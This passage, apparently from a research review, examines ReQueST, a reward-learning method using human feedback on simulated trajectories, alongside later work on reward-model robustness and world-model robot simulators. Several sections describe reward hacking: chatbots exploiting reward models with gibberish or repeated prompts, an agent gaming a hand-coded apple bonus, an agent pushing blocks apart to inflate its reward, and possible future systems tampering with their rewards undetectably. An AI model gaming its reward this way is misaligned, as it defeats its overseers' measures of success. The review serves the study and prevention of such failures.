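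A more basic objection is that people's judgements may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. When Vika announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda* (2018), Wei Dai argued in a comment that human users are known to be safe only in a narrow range of circumstances. An AI that changed a person's surroundings enough could take them outside that range, much as unfamiliar inputs can make a neural network fail. Leike replied that this was an important problem but outside the scope of the proposal, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. Dai answered that this problem cannot easily be separated from aligning an agent to one user, because if a person's preferences make sense only in familiar cases and are close to random elsewhere, an agent that follows them everywhere is not obviously aligned with that person.

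The objection is fairly strong against ReQueST, which deliberately seeks out unusual cases. The basic method also has no label for "I can't tell", so a confused user has to choose one of its three labels. This hardly matters when the user is judging a trap or a patch of grass, but it would matter for a hypothetical about, say, a new financial system, where the user's first reaction could become training data for a policy with large consequences. Raising λ would keep the queries closer to familiar cases, but they would then provide less of the information ReQueST is designed to collect.

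Leike and colleagues had also worried that people might not understand generated videos. In *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later used ReQueST with human labels in more complex environments.

### Searching for errors in language-model reward models

Chatbot developers now use reward models to score written answers, and training can push a chatbot towards poor answers that score highly. Several recent methods deliberately search for such answers, as ReQueST does for trajectories with its highest-reward queries.

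In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Human judges confirmed that between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Chatbots could train against the improved reward models for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse, but the process took about three times the usual computation.

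The method shares a weakness with ReQueST's uncertainty queries: if both reward models make the same mistake, their scores don't reveal it. In ReQueST, the user can still catch the mistake, because they also judge the trajectories with the highest predicted reward. Bukharin and colleagues avoid the need for human labels by assuming that the answers they find are bad. That assumption held up well in their tests, but it could penalise an unusual answer that is excellent. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that a loophole can resemble a creative solution, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended.

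Despite the similarities, this work doesn't appear to build on ReQueST. Bukharin and colleagues credit the idea to Amodei and colleagues and don't cite ReQueST.

The closest match to ReQueST's query formula is in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. To find bad answers with high scores, they build an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from the likeliest candidates the token that maximises

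predicted reward + α log(probability of the token)

The probabilities come from a language model that they trained to prefer bad answers. Like λ, α keeps the text readable while the first term drives the search for errors. The labels are again automatic, although Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could supply them. Retraining on the results made reward models more robust on average to changes such as misspelled or repeated harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another.

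When nothing keeps such a search realistic, it can find gibberish that the reward model scores highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose every answer passed through a fixed scrambling of its tokens before the reward model scored it. Against a reward model that had ranked first on a leading benchmark, all 800 test answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, with an average of 43.8 compared with 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the high scores depended on the particular gibberish the search had found.

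This resembles running ReQueST with λ = 0, but the consequences differ. A robot cannot carry out a physically impossible trajectory, so an error in the reward model's score for one may never matter, but a chatbot can output any string of tokens. A penalty for drifting too far from the original language model normally keeps the chatbot from producing gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off for their attack. Their result therefore shows that the errors exist, but not how often ordinary training would reach them.

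Finding one type of error also gives limited protection against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that reward models trained to resist one kind of attack, such as swapped words, often remained vulnerable to others, such as inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of training worked better and reduced reward hacking in chatbots. This somewhat supports ReQueST's use of four acquisition functions, although the two papers study very different errors.

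*HARVE* (2026) proposes a way to repair reward models without retraining them. Its test set contains 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacking answers, and all eight reward models in the study failed severely on some types of hacking. The method uses a small number of such pairs to identify the internal signals associated with hacking and makes the final score less sensitive to them, so it still requires somebody to find examples of the failure first.

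## How well ReQueST works, with simulated users and with people

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, the 2D navigation task and Car Racing. Simulated users with access to the right answers labelled every query. The researchers ran each method three times, using a different random seed each time.

The researchers compared ReQueST with two baselines that could show the user only behaviour from the training environment. In one, adapted from the 2017 preference loop, the agent tried to maximise reward under the current reward model, and the user labelled its behaviour. In the other, the agent acted at random.

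### Results with simulated users

The digit task involves no sequence of actions, so it isolates the effect of how queries are chosen. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST could synthesise an image of any digit and ask the user to name it. Its classifier was much more accurate on the test digits than the baselines' classifiers, which had learned only from images of 5 to 9.

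In navigation, ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states in a separate set of trajectories, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models identified none of them, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Those reward models also predicted high rewards beyond the goal, up and to the right, because the initial training demonstrations had moved in that direction.

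In Car Racing, ReQueST's agent earned more true reward than either baseline. The baselines' queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish between good, neutral and unsafe driving.

Another baseline used the same generative model as ReQueST but drew queries from it at random. ReQueST clearly beat this baseline in Car Racing. In the other two tasks ReQueST only learned faster, so much of its advantage over the other baselines there probably came from showing the user unvisited states rather than from how it chose them.

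Reddy and colleagues also varied λ, which sets how realistic the queries must be, and removed the four acquisition functions one at a time. At λ = ∞, every state in a query is exactly what the dynamics model predicts.

| Task | Best λ | Effect of removing one acquisition function |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Intermediate | Worse without uncertainty; without novelty, worse at first but better later |
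| Navigation | 0 (tested only against ∞) | Worse without uncertainty; no loss from removing any other |
| Car Racing | ∞ | Worst without the lowest-reward queries |

The Car Racing result supports including the lowest-reward queries. The evidence for including the highest-reward queries, which are meant to catch reward hacking, is weaker. The digit task didn't use them, and navigation went just as well without them, perhaps because the other queries exposed the same errors.

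### What the simulated results rest on

The perfect safety record comes from navigation, the easiest set-up, where the researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand instead of learning it. Each query was a single step from the starting point. With λ at 0, that step could end anywhere in the square, although a real step covered at most a hundredth of its width. In effect, the user was shown a position and said what was there, so the trap could be found without predicting how the agent moves. The researchers also chose the starting point for the test to expose the baselines' ignorance of the trap, and they call the comparison of λ values in this task a "sanity check".

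The digit result has a similar weakness. The generative model was trained on images of all ten digits, including the five missing from the baselines' training data. The equivalent for a robot would be a simulator already trained on data from the unfamiliar situations.

Car Racing was the only task in which ReQueST learned the dynamics of a sequence of actions. When the software chose both the starting image and the path, the queries were incomprehensible, even at high values of λ. The researchers therefore started each query from a real image and kept every later step feasible under the dynamics model. They also set the rewards to 10 for good steps and −1 for unsafe ones, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. The reward for one new patch of road therefore offsets the penalty for ten steps on the grass, which makes the task a poor test of strict safety.

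The data for the car's dynamics model came from random driving. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky but point out that the same model can be reused for many later tasks, so the data doesn't have to be collected again for each one.

ReQueST's advantage also depends on whether test conditions differ from training conditions. When they were the same in the digit and navigation tests, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, or did worse, because labelling real behaviour was then more useful. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST beat the baselines even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The method therefore seems most useful when deployment will differ from training, or when the important states are rare.

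### DeepMind's test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users and random data with people. Reddy was not an author, though Legg and Leike were. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena had no walls, and falling off counted as unsafe.

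Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena. They were told to visit as much of it as possible without falling off, and that eating apples was optional. Their 15,000 trajectories, each up to about 15 seconds long, were used to train a dynamics model that predicted future images.

People then judged imagined clips by drawing reward sketches. A contractor watched a 50-frame clip and used the mouse to draw a curve whose height scored the agent's behaviour at each moment. Contractors were supposed to keep the curve at zero when no apple was in view, raise it as the agent approached one, and drop it straight to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. The reward model learned to predict the curve's height from a single image.

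The sketching took ten person-hours over two rounds. In the first, a contractor sketched 500 clips of random behaviour. In the second, the software searched for clips with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and a contractor sketched 200 of them. The study did not use the uncertainty and novelty queries.

With sketches based on distance, an agent could get the most reward by standing next to an apple forever, so the researchers wrote a bonus by hand. It added 100 points when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, which usually meant that the agent had eaten an apple. ReQueST is designed to catch reward hacking in a learned reward, but the agent sometimes hacked this hand-written bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

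### Fewer accidents, fewer apples

The comparison agent used standard reinforcement learning with the true rewards. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The ReQueST agent ate about two apples per episode and had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. An agent moving at random ate about one apple per episode and fell off in roughly half its episodes.

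All the unsafe events during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had made little effort to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

To check whether the agent had needed those mistakes, the researchers removed every trajectory with an unsafe state, trained a new dynamics model and collected new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence that ReQueST can learn from safe data alone. It helped that the edge was visible and that contractors gave low scores before the agent reached it, so the dynamics model never had to predict a fall.

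The researchers also tried the good, neutral and unsafe labels used in 2020. With these, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch also gives information about the moments when the agent is getting closer to an apple.

In the dangerous-blocks version, the environment signalled the standard agent's reward through the distance between two red blocks, and touching either block counted as unsafe. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the episode ended, and it hardly performed the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. The setup favours ReQueST, whose rewards came from the sketches and could not be raised by moving the blocks,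 but it illustrates a real benefit of keeping the source of reward out of the agent's reach.

Rahtz and colleagues' count of training accidents covers only the contractors' mistakes. It leaves out any accidents that happened when the researchers tested agents in the actual arena to choose the reward model's settings. They note that choosing settings this way would not be possible in a real-world application. Ideally, they would have tested the agents in the learned simulator, but its predictions were not accurate enough over a whole episode.

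The dynamics model's predictions showed apples flickering in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. More data reduced the model's error smoothly, but some of these faults remained even with 100,000 trajectories, so the researchers suspect that the network's design was the main limit. Adding sketches beyond about 250 didn't help. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes for a 15-second episode with the work spread across 50 machines.

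### Waiting for queries

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested ReQueST on Car Racing with human labels in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Constructing one 50-step query took more than three minutes, so the 75 queries used for the best ReQueST model required about 242 minutes of waiting, not counting the time spent labelling.

Their alternative is to let the user drive inside the learned simulator. Five minutes of driving gave the user enough material to label, and the resulting agent earned somewhat more reward, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06). The two agents spent similar amounts of time on the grass. Asking the user to compare pairs of clips improved the driving more, for the same labelling time. When the user also said whether each clip was safe, the car left the road less often but drove more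 cautiously. That benefit disappeared once more than about 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

These results come mainly from one labeller, with ten test drives per model. A person driving also explores only the dangers they think of, while ReQueST's search can find mistakes that nobody anticipated. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest running a few rounds of automatic search after the user has driven.

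### Getting enough safe data

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their data requirement might not carry over to harder tasks. Twenty people can explore an arena in parallel, but few can fly a helicopter safely. The data would also have to include aerobatic manoeuvres, because the helicopter moves differently in them than in ordinary flight. They hope that training on other data beforehand would reduce the burden.

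Large video models now make this possible. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after a series of movements. They checked it against more than 1,600 real trials of eight robot policies. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

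The simulator could also test situations that would be dangerous to set up. The researchers edited hazards into images of the robot's workspace and ran a policy in the simulated scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. Real robots did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. So the simulator predicted unsafe behaviour without anyone first recording an accident in those scenes, though its designers still needed a large collection of robot data to adapt Veo.

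Robots can learn in such simulators too. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), Sharma, Sun and colleagues trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model, starting from a single image and a written instruction for each task. On a real robot, the policy's success rate rose from 4 to 72 percent at putting a toy eggplant in a sink and from 40 to 58 percent at opening a drawer. The policy had already learned from demonstrations, and the study did not measure safety. Training works only if the starting image resembles the video model's training data.

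Even then, an improving policy will reach states missing from the simulator's training data. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in these states. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by recording their robot's real attempts and retraining the video model on them. That is reasonable for a task with a drawer, but it again requires the robot to act before the simulator is reliable.

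People may be able to correct a simulator without new recordings. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing them two clips generated by the simulator and asking which is more physically realistic. Someone asked which clip is better might judge only the result and choose one where a robot reaches its goal by passing through a wall. In small mazes, 1,600 answers about realism raised the share of correct predictions from 88 to 97 percent. However, a program gave the answers, and training a simulator this way from scratch took about a million.

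### Learning about failure from safe behaviour

Some hazards, unlike the cliff edge, have no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state differs very little from one that ends with a broken cup. They suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups and hoping it generalises to porcelain.

Recent evidence suggests that successful behaviour alone is often a poor guide to such failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave learned simulators sequences of actions that had failed on a real robot arm moving a cup. When the simulators had been further trained only on successful demonstrations, 90 percent of their predictions looked more like success than failure. The researchers then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, carried them out and added the results to the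 training data, which cut the figure to 33 percent. In one set of simulated tasks, a similar method also raised the share of successful actions wrongly predicted to fail from 31 to 38 percent.

This seems to conflict with the apple study, where removing the accidents made little difference, but the type of data probably explains the discrepancy. Demonstrations tend to contain one action for each situation, so a model can predict them well without relying much on the action. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors explored in many directions, and moving towards the edge looks much like moving anywhere else. A failed grasp, by contrast, involves physics absent from successful grasps.

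Results also vary between simulators. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) gives examples in which a simulator adapted only on successful demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target.

Conventional physics software can supply some of the missing failures. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes 62,000 simulated trajectories, made by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful grasps. Training on them improved predictions of real failures, and adding grasps that closed without securing the object reduced prediction errors about the object in such cases by 18 percent. This is a safer version of the plastic cup, but it requires a physics simulator for the task, which ReQueST was meant not to need.

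A robot can also become more cautious when its simulator turns out to be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. An ensemble's disagreement stayed low there because its members made the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's system compares each prediction with what the robot observes. When the error grows, the system plans for the worst outcome within a correspondingly wider range and switches to a safer action. This prevented a collision that other methods did not. ReQueST's planner starts each plan from the current state but relies on its dynamics model just as much after a prediction error. Cao and Bansal's correction depends on an error appearing early enough to act on, which may not happen with the porcelain cup.

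### Dangers that people can recognise

Better simulators do less to reduce ReQueST's reliance on human judgement. Choromanski and colleagues had people score the simulated videos, which sometimes contained objects that appeared from nowhere and lasted only eight seconds, too short to show a hazard that develops over several minutes. Sharma and colleagues saved labour by replacing the human judge with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, but they report that such judges can mistake failure for success. A model that assesses whether a robot completed its task also has not learned what a particular user considers unsafe.

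Rahtz and colleagues think people can recognise the dangers in most tasks of current practical interest. They are more worried about future systems that tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't detect. Contractors could see an agent bump into a red block, but subtler tampering might look like ordinary behaviour even in a perfect simulation. The researchers look to recursive reward modelling and similar methods for those cases.
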